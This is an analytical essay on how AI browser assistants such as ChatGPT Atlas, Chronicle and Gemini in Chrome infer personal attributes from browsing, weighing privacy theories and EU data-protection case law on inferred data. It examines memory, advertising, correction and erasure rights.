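OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, also wrote memories from browsing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives the example of someone asking ChatGPT to find the job postings they looked at last week and summarise trends in the industry before their interviews.

These browser memories were optional. If a user turned them on, OpenAI's servers received the contents of pages, whereas Firefox sends only titles and searches. A model then summarised the pages, and people with a recent version of macOS could have this done on their own computer instead. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI deleted the page contents immediately after summarising them and the summaries within seven days. It used the summaries to write the memories, which had no stated expiry date and remained until the user deleted the browsing history behind them. Users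 could also archive a memory, which stopped ChatGPT from using it.

OpenAI filtered the summaries to keep out identity numbers, addresses, medical records and financial information, and produced no summaries for some sites, such as adult sites. Its published examples do not include religion or immigration status, which are both on Mozilla's list. A filter that looks for medical records might let through an article about an illness, although the article may be just as good a clue to the reader's health.

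Some of the sample memories closely match the browsing record, such as that the user finds dinner recipes on a particular site. Another, based on several travel sites, is that the user is planning a trip to Big Sur, California. Mozilla's rules about imagined actions would allow that statement, but the intent is still inferred.

By default, OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people visited. But if a user had allowed training on their chats, that permission also covered any browser memories that informed those chats. A statement inferred from a user's browsing could therefore reach the training data through a chat.

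OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, about 30 days after an announcement planned for 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms the retirement. Users could previously read and archive their browser memories in the browser's settings, but they now have to send OpenAI a request about their data. OpenAI warns them not to assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings deletes that data.

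OpenAI directs former Atlas users to its ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. Itdaily's *OpenAI bids farewell to Atlas* quotes the company as saying that the extension's new features build on what it learned from Atlas. Neither the app nor the extension directly replaces browser memories. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the June 2026 documentation for a related extension, the assistant must ask each time it wants to use the browsing history, and users cannot grant permanent permission. OpenAI stores browsing activity only when it becomes part of a task.

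Chronicle, a preview feature in OpenAI's Codex app for Mac, is closer to the general user models of Shaikh and colleagues, which also captured the screen regularly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*, it sends the screenshots to OpenAI's servers and is not available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. It saves the resulting memories on the user's computer in unencrypted text files. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, users can read and edit these files, and the feature deletes screenshots after six hours. Users can therefore correct individual statements more directly than in Atlas, but anyone else with access to the computer can also change them.

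### Gemini in Chrome

Google's assistant, Gemini, is built into Chrome. It reads the tabs the user shares with it and marks them with a glowing underline, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. It can also find a page the user visited earlier if they sync their Chrome history, but this feature is not available in Incognito mode. A separate AI history search stores the contents of visited pages on the user's computer, according to Google's *Search your browsing history in Chrome with AI*.

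An assistant can find an old page without concluding anything about the person. However, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers Gemini in Chrome, lists "personalised insights" among the information Google collects, along with page content and addresses from Chrome, and Search and YouTube history from connected services. The list does not link the insights to a particular source. Google thus groups its system's conclusions about people with records of what they did.

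Eligible users can review and change a summary of what Gemini remembers. Google keeps Gemini activity for 18 months by default, but users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Android Authority reported in January 2026 that Gemini in Chrome would gain Personal Intelligence, which draws on Gmail, Photos and past chats. Gemini could then use an email to support an inference it made from a web page.

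Profiles can also move between companies. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it remembers, and pastes the result into Gemini. Before pasting, the user can read the statements and remove any that are wrong. But unless the old assistant marks its guesses, nothing distinguishes an inferred statement such as "likes Nirvana" from something the user said. Google's notice classes imported chats as information the user provides, and a pasted list of memories would presumably be classed the same way.

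Gaertner also traces how companies have advertised memory. In 2024 OpenAI promised to save people from repeating information. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that Copilot, which Microsoft also builds into Edge, "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". In effect, Suleyman was promising that Copilot would infer people's characteristics as well as store what they disclosed, which was all OpenAI had promised.

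### Advertising

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that when ad personalisation is on, past chats and memory can help decide which advertisements appear. Inferences stored in memory can therefore affect which advertisements a person sees. Personalised advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

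Advertisers do not receive the memories or the chats, only totals such as how many people saw or clicked an advertisement. OpenAI also does not place advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This rule has the same weakness as Mozilla's filter because it depends on the topic of the conversation. An advertisement can appear near a conversation about flights even if the memory that helped choose the advertisement suggests the user's nationality.

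Advertisers can still learn something about a person who clicks, because they choose whom to target and supply hints about the conversations they want to appear in. If a money transfer company could target people planning a trip to the Philippines, anyone who reached its website through that advertisement would probably be planning one, and the company could record this with their name when they opened an account. This could happen without OpenAI sharing any personal data, but it depends on how narrowly OpenAI lets advertisers choose their audience.

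Users can see more of how ChatGPT selects advertisements than of how it uses memory in general. They can view the topics it uses to select them, labelled "Interests" in a screenshot from OpenAI, and ask why they saw a particular advertisement. They can also stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory for advertising while keeping memory on for other uses.

OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. It identifies these accounts by combining the age people state with a prediction based partly on when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. The prediction protects minors who gave a false age or none, but it also means that OpenAI judges the age of adults who never asked it to.

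Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if this changes. But when Gemini works with another Google service, such as YouTube, that service may save and use the activity under its own policies.

The table compares the systems on these points. "OpenAI" and "Google" in the third column mean the company's servers.

| System | Main sources | Processing | Visible to the user | Editable | Advertising |
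|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Chrome extensions, 2025 | Typed questions; pages where someone uses the assistant | Makers' servers, or OpenAI | Not measured | Not measured | Use unknown; some send data to analytics firms |
| ChatGPT saved memories | Chats | OpenAI | Yes, as a list | Yes | Yes, if the user allows it |
| ChatGPT's newer memory | Chats, files, connected apps | OpenAI | In part, as a summary | Yes, through corrections | Yes, if the user allows it |
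| Atlas browser memories, until August 2026 | Page contents | OpenAI, or the user's Mac | Yes | Archive or delete | Not among the signals OpenAI lists |
| Chronicle | Screenshots | OpenAI; memories stored on the Mac | Yes, as text files | Yes | None; it requires a plan without advertisements |
| Gemini in Chrome | Shared tabs, visited pages, other Google services | Google | Summary, for eligible users | Yes, in the summary | Google says it does not use chats |

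## How an inferred attribute differs from a disclosed one

Suppose two profiles of the nurse from the invented week contain the same sentence, "is on a temporary work visa". In one, she typed it herself on a bank's application form. In the other, a model wrote it after reading the titles of the pages she had opened. Anyone who reads the profiles can act on them in the same way, but the nurse's own position is very different in the two cases.

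| | Typed into a form | Inferred from browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The nurse | A model, from page titles and general knowledge |
| Whether she knows it exists | Yes | Only if the company shows her |
| How it can be false | She lies or makes a slip | The model guesses badly, or someone else opened the pages |
| Confidence | No score, but the bank can ask for proof | Perhaps a score, which may disappear when the statement moves to another system |
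| Withholding it | She leaves the box blank | She avoids every page that might suggest it |
| Correcting or deleting it | She knows what she said and to whom | She has to find it first, and the model may write it again |
| Whether its sensitivity is visible at collection | Yes, in the question | Often not until the model combines the pages |

A disclosed attribute is not always more accurate than an inferred one. People give false ages, which is one reason OpenAI also predicts age. But people who lie know that the information is false and who received it. A model's wrong guess may go unnoticed, because the company cannot check it and the person has never seen it.

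The nurse can also see that the bank's question is sensitive and decide whether to answer it to get the loan. To withhold the same fact from a model, she would have to know in advance which pages the model could infer it from. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to anticipate what a model could infer even from text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a borrower who tells a lender only her name and address, and an AI agent infers from them that she is a woman in a small town. The borrower "did not initiate and could not have refused" that flow of information.

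Some inferred attributes have no disclosed counterpart. Data brokers have sorted older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside into a group called "Rural everlasting". The brokers made up this category, so nobody could have entered it on a form. Someone in the group can dispute their age or address, but it is hard to say what would make the label itself false.

### Inference as a harm in itself

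A company that infers an attribute could argue that it only analyzed data it already had. The best-known answer comes from *contextual integrity*, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, this is now a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among law and computer science scholars who work on policy.

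Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. Sharing sensitive information can preserve privacy, as when the nurse tells an immigration lawyer about her visa in confidence. When a browser assistant infers that she has the visa, the fact is the same, but the sender is a piece of software, the recipient is a technology company, and the terms are those of a privacy policy.

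Nissenbaum argues that companies assume the rules for raw data also cover whatever they infer from it. On that assumption, a shop allowed to keep a record of a customer's toiletries and vitamins may also keep its inference that she is pregnant. Many people would instead protect the purchase records as carefully as the pregnancy. Nissenbaum holds that neither set of rules transfers automatically and that each flow of information needs its own justification. She compares the problem to fertiliser bombs, which are dangerous even though their ingredients are harmless. In 2011 the US government proposed a register of people who buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate, one of those ingredients.

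The bomb analogy also supports the other side, since a bomb does its damage when someone uses it. But governments control the ingredients because intervening after the explosion is too late. The same reasoning applies to an inference if its harm is hard to undo, as when an employer learns of a diagnosis, but not to one that only leads to a misdirected advertisement.

Contextual integrity produces the clearest answers where norms are old, as in medicine. Nissenbaum concedes that with new technology it may be impossible to find an established norm, and browser memories are only about a year old. The fallback is to weigh the interests of the people affected, wider values and the purposes of the setting, and reasonable people will weigh these differently.

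The legal scholar Daniel Solove uses the term *aggregation* for the harm of putting scattered facts together. Nissenbaum similarly argues that one company recording your shopping trolley every time differs from ten people each glimpsing it on different days. In the earlier calculation for the nurse, for example, the exam page alone was weak evidence of who she was, but four pages together were much stronger. An inference does not always require aggregation, however, because a single page about living with a particular illness may be enough.

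*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) defines a violation as predicting personal information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Mühlhoff emphasizes that such predictions draw on other people's data. They don't require stealing data or unmasking anonymous records, which are older threats. If a few percent of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation, the company has enough examples to estimate everyone else's, so a minority's disclosures determine what can be predicted about the majority.

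Language models extend this to people who never used the same service, because the models learn such links from what other people have written.

Mühlhoff's definition is broad enough to cover a bank adviser's hunch about a customer, and he accepts that bank advisers, doctors and recruiters made such predictions long before computers did. He considers the scale new, since a finished model can assess millions of people at almost no extra cost. He therefore adds a second definition, in which predictive privacy protects the community against the predictive power of large data processors. This second definition fits the problem better, but it gives the nurse weaker grounds for a personal complaint.

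An attribute can be inferred about people who never disclosed it. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) cites a 2009 study that inferred Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friends, and the much-repeated story that the American retailer Target worked out that a teenager was pregnant because her shopping resembled that of pregnant customers. Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* uses "privacy dependencies" for cases in which what one person shares helps others learn about someone else. ThinkND's *Our Data Privacy and the Issue With Inferences* reports legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's view that such inferences harm privacy even if no financial loss or identity theft follows. If only those later harms counted, a company could dismiss every complaint made before they occurred.

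### The smoker and the insurer

The strongest case on the other side starts with a parable in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011). A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of Mary, whom it knows to be a smoker. The harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation, since her premium would rise whether or not she took part in the study. The finding may also help her by leading her to quit.

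Dwork uses the parable to explain *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee for people whose records are in a dataset. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one person's record. An analysis *K*, which includes some deliberate randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The smaller ε is, the less one record can change the result. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the study would have a 90% chance of reporting the link with cancer without Mary's record. With her record, the chance must lie between about 89% and 91%. She can therefore take part knowing that her own data will hardly affect what the insurer learns.

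In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) apply the argument to a dispute over the US census. Other researchers had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and the researchers took this as a sign that differential privacy might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues reply that calling the prediction a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They argue that the result shows the method working, because it preserved a pattern in the population without exposing anyone's census answers.

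They are right that publishing a pattern in census data does not reveal what any voter wrote on the form. But they go too far in claiming that a prediction based on the pattern is not about the individual at all, on the grounds that it changes when she moves house or changes her name. Someone who uses the pattern to list named voters with a guessed ethnicity next to each has made a statement about each of them, just as an insurer that sends Mary a higher bill because of a prediction is treating the prediction as being about her.

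Mühlhoff calls the step from group statistics to a judgment about one person the "prediction gap". A study can establish that smokers as a group get cancer more often, but he argues that the statistics alone do not justify treating Alice as a bad risk because she smokes, which is a bet on a single case. Insurers would answer that their business is pricing such bets, and that a bet at the right odds is rational. The disagreement is then about whether the bet is fair to Alice, which statistics cannot settle.

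Mary's case also differs from the nurse's in that Mary's insurer already knew she smoked, perhaps because she had told it, while the nurse had told nobody anything. The cases would be more alike if the insurer had worked out that Mary smoked from the pages she had read about nicotine gum.

Differential privacy cannot help the nurse here because it limits how much a result can depend on one person's record, and a profile of her is useful only if it depends on her record. If swapping her browsing history for a stranger's barely changed a system's description of her, the system would satisfy the guarantee but could not personalise anything.

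Much of the dispute comes from two uses of the word "privacy". *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) describes differential privacy as a property of an algorithm and contextual integrity as a standard for flows of information in society, and proposes using the social setting to choose the privacy parameter ε. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang point out that someone can learn private facts about one person from other people's records, and that differential privacy by assumption does not count this as a violation. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) proposes measuring this separately, by how much an analysis adds to what an attacker can learn about people whose records the attacker has not seen.

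In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists". He suspects that companies promote differential privacy to preserve discriminatory business models. He may be right about some companies, but their motives are a weak objection to differential privacy itself, which is meant to prevent the exposure of records, not prediction. A company could adopt both protections.

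### Facts already implied by lawful data

Dwork's argument concerns learning a pattern, while Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends applying a pattern to an individual. His "Inference Principle" holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, although Smith does not realise that dialysis implies this. In another, Jones tells his neighbour all about his pickup truck. The neighbour, a data scientist, uses a model he trained on public data to infer that Jones probably votes Republican, which Jones wanted to keep to himself. Mainz sees no violation in either case because each step was legitimate.

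Mainz is answering the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who hold that people give up privacy only over what they intended to make public. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to support medical research. A researcher works out from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. Most people will feel that the researcher has wronged her. But Rumbold and Wilson accept that, on their view, Sherlock Holmes would also wrong her if he deduced the disorder from her conversation at a party, even if he told nobody. Mainz adds that their view would also require Jones's neighbour to look away from the truck, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about it.

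This is a good objection to a duty on people, who can't easily stop themselves drawing conclusions, but it has much less force against software. A company can leave out the step in which a model writes statements about the user, or instruct the model to skip certain topics, as Mozilla does, without avoiding the pages themselves. Other people can also read an inference stored in a file, and other programs can copy it, unlike a belief in a neighbour's head.

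The principle is also limited to information obtained legitimately, and Mainz is willing to concede that companies obtained much of their personal data illegitimately. If Tom had asked about the dialysis to exploit Smith's ignorance, Mainz says, he might have obtained the information by deception. A company that asks for browsing history "to help you find pages again" and then uses it to describe people could face a similar charge.

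The phrase "already implied" also assumes that the data do imply the conclusion. Being on dialysis almost certainly means having kidney failure, but reading a page about sending money abroad does not imply having family in the Philippines. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) criticises the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". It observes that people who trust purely statistical evidence often accept it without any justification for linking the data to the trait. The weak results for party preference and income support this caution. The same caution also limits the case against inference, because a model that can't work out how people vote has not exposed private information.

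If inference is harmless in itself, the harm must come from how the inference is used. A study by Monteiro and colleagues partly supports this. The 18 participants usually reacted with curiosity to the 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. On a five-point scale, they rated their comfort at 3.75 with the chatbot's maker using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with other companies' tools acting on it.

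But how the inferences might be used does not explain all of the participants' discomfort. The 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for the 82 that were lowest on both measures. Another 12 were intrusive but unsurprising and averaged 3.17. Fifteen of the 18 participants objected to how the system could have known something, before anyone had used that information. Eighteen people, most of whom use chatbots daily, are not a representative sample, and they were judging chats in which they had chosen what to type. People have less reason to expect a system to profile them from their browsing.

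The two cases are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. Learning that smokers get cancer does not wrong Mary, and a guess that nobody stores does little harm. But storing a sentence about someone's visa, health or religion creates a record that the person never made and that others can use. The harm may come months later, when it is much harder to trace.

### Deleting the pages and keeping the sentence

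Privacy rules often focus on how much data a company collects and how long it keeps it, but a company can delete the data and keep what it inferred. With Atlas, OpenAI soon deleted the pages but kept the memories it had written from them. In the advertising study by Chen and colleagues, the final profiles needed only the session summaries, so someone running the same process could have deleted every advertisement once the summaries were written and still made the same guesses.

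The short sentence can reveal more in practice than the five pages, although it strictly contains less information. Anyone with the pages and a good model could write "Filipino nurse on a temporary visa" again, but nobody can recover the pages from it. A flatmate who glances at a long browsing history may notice nothing, but will understand the sentence at once. A company can search a million profiles for the word "visa" far more easily than it can reinterpret a million histories. The sentence also omits the evidence that would let a reader doubt it, such as the recruiter's other pages.

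An ordinary browser keeps months of history on the user's computer but does not infer anything from it. It may expose less than a memory file does, even though it holds far more data.

### Collecting less and staying on the device

*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the data a task needs. It reduces inference when evidence builds up slowly, as it did for age in the advertising study. But in Zaman and Garimella's study of chats, the first twentieth of a history revealed gender almost as well as the whole, so discarding the rest would have done little to protect people. A single page might be enough to reveal a rare illness.

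Monteiro and colleagues conclude that collecting less data cannot fully control what a model infers, because the model can still draw conclusions from whatever remains. They propose a second check after the model writes a statement, when the user decides whether the system may keep, reuse or share it. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues more broadly that some uses of data may be intrusive because they work well, no matter how carefully developers use privacy techniques to protect each person's records.

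*On-device processing* means that the model runs on the user's own computer. The company never receives the pages, so hackers who break into its servers can't get them there either. If Firefox had worked this way, it would not have sent the nurse's page titles to Mozilla's server to be turned into memories.

The conclusion still exists, though, now on a computer that other people may use. The flatmates can read a memory file stored on the laptop. An assistant can put the inferred fact into a web search or a message to another company, which sends it off the device even if the pages stay there. Other software on the same computer can also make its own inferences. Chen and colleagues warn that a browser extension with an innocent purpose, such as blocking advertisements or finding coupons, could read the screen and profile its user, and that reviewers who check extensions for malicious code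 might not notice.

Local processing can also make mistakes harder to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an organisation must know what the agents it deploys infer, including in their written reasoning. A company that never sees the inferences can't do this directly, so it would have to test the software on volunteers or invented browsing histories before release, and let users inspect their own results.

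Both measures leave open whether the system should write the statement at all. A tool that finds last week's visa page needs the page but not a statement about the reader's immigration status.

### When the inference is wrong

A model may conclude that the recruiter in the invented week, who is a citizen, is a nurse on a temporary visa. It is unclear whether this violates the recruiter's privacy, because the conclusion is false. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their right to privacy, but his defence of inference assumes, for the sake of argument, that the inference is correct, so it doesn't settle the recruiter's case. Monteiro and colleagues call this kind of error *misrepresentation* and distinguish it from *exposure*, in which an accurate inference reveals something the person wanted hidden. Of the inferences that made their participants uncomfortable,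 22 were wrong and 15 were accurate.

A false inference can do as much harm as a true one. If a lender treats temporary visas as a risk, the nurse and the recruiter both get a worse offer. For this reason, Mühlhoff holds that a prediction can be a violation even if it is inaccurate. Where people face violence for being gay or leaving a religion, a false label can be as dangerous as a true one. The recruiter is also less likely than the nurse to work out what happened, since nothing in their life explains it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe inferences about people as often "non-intuitive and unverifiable".

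More accurate models would help the recruiter but expose the nurse. They might also need to collect more data about everyone, because the easiest way to tell the two apart is to read their messages as well as their page titles, as Firefox's newer design does.

Correcting a false inference often means disclosing the truth to the company that guessed, even if the person had chosen not to share it. The recruiter has to state their real job to replace "nurse". If a system labels a woman as a man, she can hardly object without revealing her gender. Someone listed under the wrong religion must either name the right one or leave the error in place. On the shared laptop, a flatmate who says "that wasn't me" implies that it was one of the other two.

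Corrections also make a system's labels more reliable for the people who stay silent. Suppose a system labels 100 people as foreign-trained nurses and is right about 66 of them. If half of the other 34 object and the system removes their labels, 66 of the remaining 83 labels are true, or about 80%. If all 34 object, every remaining label is true.

People could avoid some of this by disputing the evidence instead of the conclusion. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to tell the system that it was wrong because she had asked about something only once. She could say so without revealing anything new about herself. This works only if the system still links its conclusion to the pages or messages behind it. Deleting that evidence protects the nurse if someone steals the file, but it can leave the recruiter with nothing to dispute.

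## How the law treats inferred attributes

If a model wrongly infers that a recruiter is a nurse, the recruiter's legal claim over that inference in the European Union depends on whether it is *personal data*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines this as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The person need not have supplied the information, and the Article 29 Working Party wrote in 2007 that it need not be true or proven either.

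### Opinions and conclusions as personal data

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, at first took a narrow view of which conclusions about a person count as personal data. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal notes in which officials had assessed their cases. The Court held that the facts in a note, such as the applicant's nationality or religion, were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. The right of access exists so that people can check the data about them and have mistakes corrected, and the Court thought an applicant could not check a legal analysis in this way.

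*Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) makes it hard for a company to argue that a model's conclusions are like that analysis. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, asked the Irish accountants' institute for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF (C-487/21), the Court added that personal data include information that results from processing other data, such as an assessment of someone's ability to pay.

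On this reading, "Studies for nursing licence exam" is personal data even if a model wrote it and it is false. The reasoning that Firefox stores beside each memory is probably personal data too. The legal analysis in *YS* concerned how the law applied to an applicant, whereas a sentence explaining why someone seems to be a nurse is about that person. The profile from the flatmates' shared laptop is harder to classify because it describes nobody. It would still relate to the account holder through its effect, since the assistant uses it to answer them.

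### Sensitive facts by deduction

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This data includes information about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An inference about someone's religion clearly falls into this category, but it is less clear whether the record of pages used to make the inference does too.

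The main precedent is the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *OT* (C-184/20). Lithuania's ethics commission found that OT, who ran an organisation that received public money, had failed to file a declaration of private interests. The law required the commission to publish much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing such data counted as processing special category data, because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the name even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

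Article 9 of the GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin, politics or religion, which suggests that deductions count, but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a closer link between the data and the topic. The Court refused to give health and sexual orientation less protection because of this difference. It pointed out that the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the stricter rules for sensitive data.

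*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) applied Article 9 to browsing. Facebook used cookies and embedded tools to collect data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, and linked the data to their accounts. The CJEU held that this falls under Article 9's prohibition where it allows sensitive information to be revealed. In some cases a visit is enough, even if the person types nothing into the site. The prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. People do not make their visits public simply by opening a page, so a company cannot use the exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public".

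In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not explicitly consented to the use of their health data. The CJEU explained in a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), that a customer's name, address and order together are health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. This holds even though the customer may have been buying for somebody else, because "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for them is enough.

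The Court decided *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) on the same day. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Facebook had shown him advertisements aimed at gay men. The judges held that his remark did not entitle Meta to personalise advertising using other data about his orientation, collected from outside websites and apps. Disclosing a fact once therefore does not allow a company to infer it again from browsing. They also held that the GDPR's data minimisation rule forbids a platform from using all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

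### The invented week under Article 9

In the invented week, the page about sleeping in the daytime is closest to Lindenapotheke because it suggests a health complaint with some probability. The flights to Manila suggest ethnic origin much less directly. The nursing exam suggests only an occupation, which is not on the list. Immigration status and nationality are not on it either, although a visa page may add to the evidence of ethnic origin.

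In the three cases about indirect evidence, the data were fairly closely linked to the sensitive fact. They were a partner's name, a medicine, and a visit to a site on a sensitive subject. If Article 9 covered every page visit that slightly changed the probability of a sensitive fact, it would cover nearly all browsing. A flight search, for example, is weak evidence of nationality, and therefore of religion. The Court has not said how probable a deduction must be for Article 9 to apply, and in *Meta* it left the German court to decide whether the data "actually allow" the information to be revealed.

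That uncertainty concerns the pages, and most of it disappears when a model writes down its inference. Suppose a model stores "Catholic" based on the 56% guess calculated earlier. The entry states the religion directly, and under *Meta* it does not matter whether the guess is right, so the recruiter is protected as well as the nurse. A company that keeps a list of page titles may therefore have a better argument under Article 9 than one that keeps a false statement about the reader's faith.

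*Meta* also affects how an assistant should collect a trace. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time, the Court treats the whole set as prohibited unless an exception applies. A filter that drops pages on the user's own computer, as Firefox's word lists do, is at least an attempt to separate them before collection. A filter that runs on a server after the model has read everything is too late. This would matter for Firefox if Mozilla launched Smart Window in Europe.

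Newer EU laws add little protection against inferences from browsing. The AI Act bans systems that infer race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces, but has no equivalent ban on inferring them from page visits. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special category data. It is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as an online platform under this rule.

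### Access, correction and erasure

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and ask why it uses the data, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. In its guidelines on access, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) includes inferred data, such as the results of a personalisation process. People can ask without knowing what the company has inferred about them.

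Correction under Article 16 works less well. In *Nowak*, the Court said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought of the answers, but not because the candidate disagreed with the mark. If a court applied this to a model, it might treat "seems to be a nurse" as an accurate record of the model's guess, even if the guess was wrong. The flatmates have a stronger case for correction, because the Court also gave the example of scripts mixed up between candidates, and their profile has much the same fault.

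The Working Party's profiling guidelines describe a surgery's computer placing a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. If the patient never develops it, the classification was not necessarily inaccurate, because it concerned a likelihood. The patient can still add their own statement. By this logic, "66% likely to be a foreign-trained nurse" is harder for the recruiter to correct than "is a foreign-trained nurse", even though it is more honest.

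Someone who wants a correction may also have to prove the mistake. In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), a refugee in Hungary asked the authorities to correct the gender recorded in the asylum register. The CJEU held that officials could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not demand proof of surgery. A person may therefore still have to reveal personal information to correct a false record, though the law limits how much.

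Article 17 gives a person the right to have data erased only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right applies separately to the memory and the pages, since each is personal data. But erasing a memory may not stop the system from writing it again.

An objection under Article 21 applies to future processing. If a company relies on legitimate interests, the person can object to the profiling, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A person can object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, without giving reasons, and the company cannot refuse. The recruiter would do best to ask for erasure and object at the same time.

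The right to object doesn't apply when a company processes data because its contract with the user requires it. Under *Meta*, that processing must be objectively indispensable to the main subject of the contract (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023, reproduced by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, FRA). A browser can open web pages without describing the person who reads them, although a company could argue that it sells a personal assistant, not a browser.

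The Working Party's guidelines exclude inferences altogether from the right to data portability, the only right regulators treat this way. The nurse can move her browsing history to a rival assistant, but she has no right to move the profile inferred from it. This is a small loss for her because she can still get a copy of the profile through an access request.

### Explaining an automated decision

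Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score to grant or refuse a contract. The German credit agency in the case had argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions. The court's holding could also apply to an assistant's maker that sold lenders scores for how likely users are to be temporary residents.

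*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) settled how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her credit as too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that sending her the formula would not be enough. It might be suitable to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

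The suggestion about different data closely matches the earlier check of removing a page and running the model again. The recruiter could reasonably ask a lender whether the outcome would have been the same without the visa page. A rationale written by the model would be a weaker answer than the result of running it again without that page.

Article 22 does not cover most uses of memory, because effects such as a poor choice of restaurant are not significant. The Working Party thought that it usually does not cover targeted advertising either, but that it can when, for example, a company exploits what it knows about someone's vulnerability.

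### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt published their proposal in 2019, after *YS* and *Nowak* but before most of the other judgments. They argued that EU law protected inferences less than other personal data. People could often see the data but could rarely challenge what was inferred from it. The Court had interpreted data protection law as meant to ensure that data was processed lawfully, leaving the quality of assessments to other areas of law.

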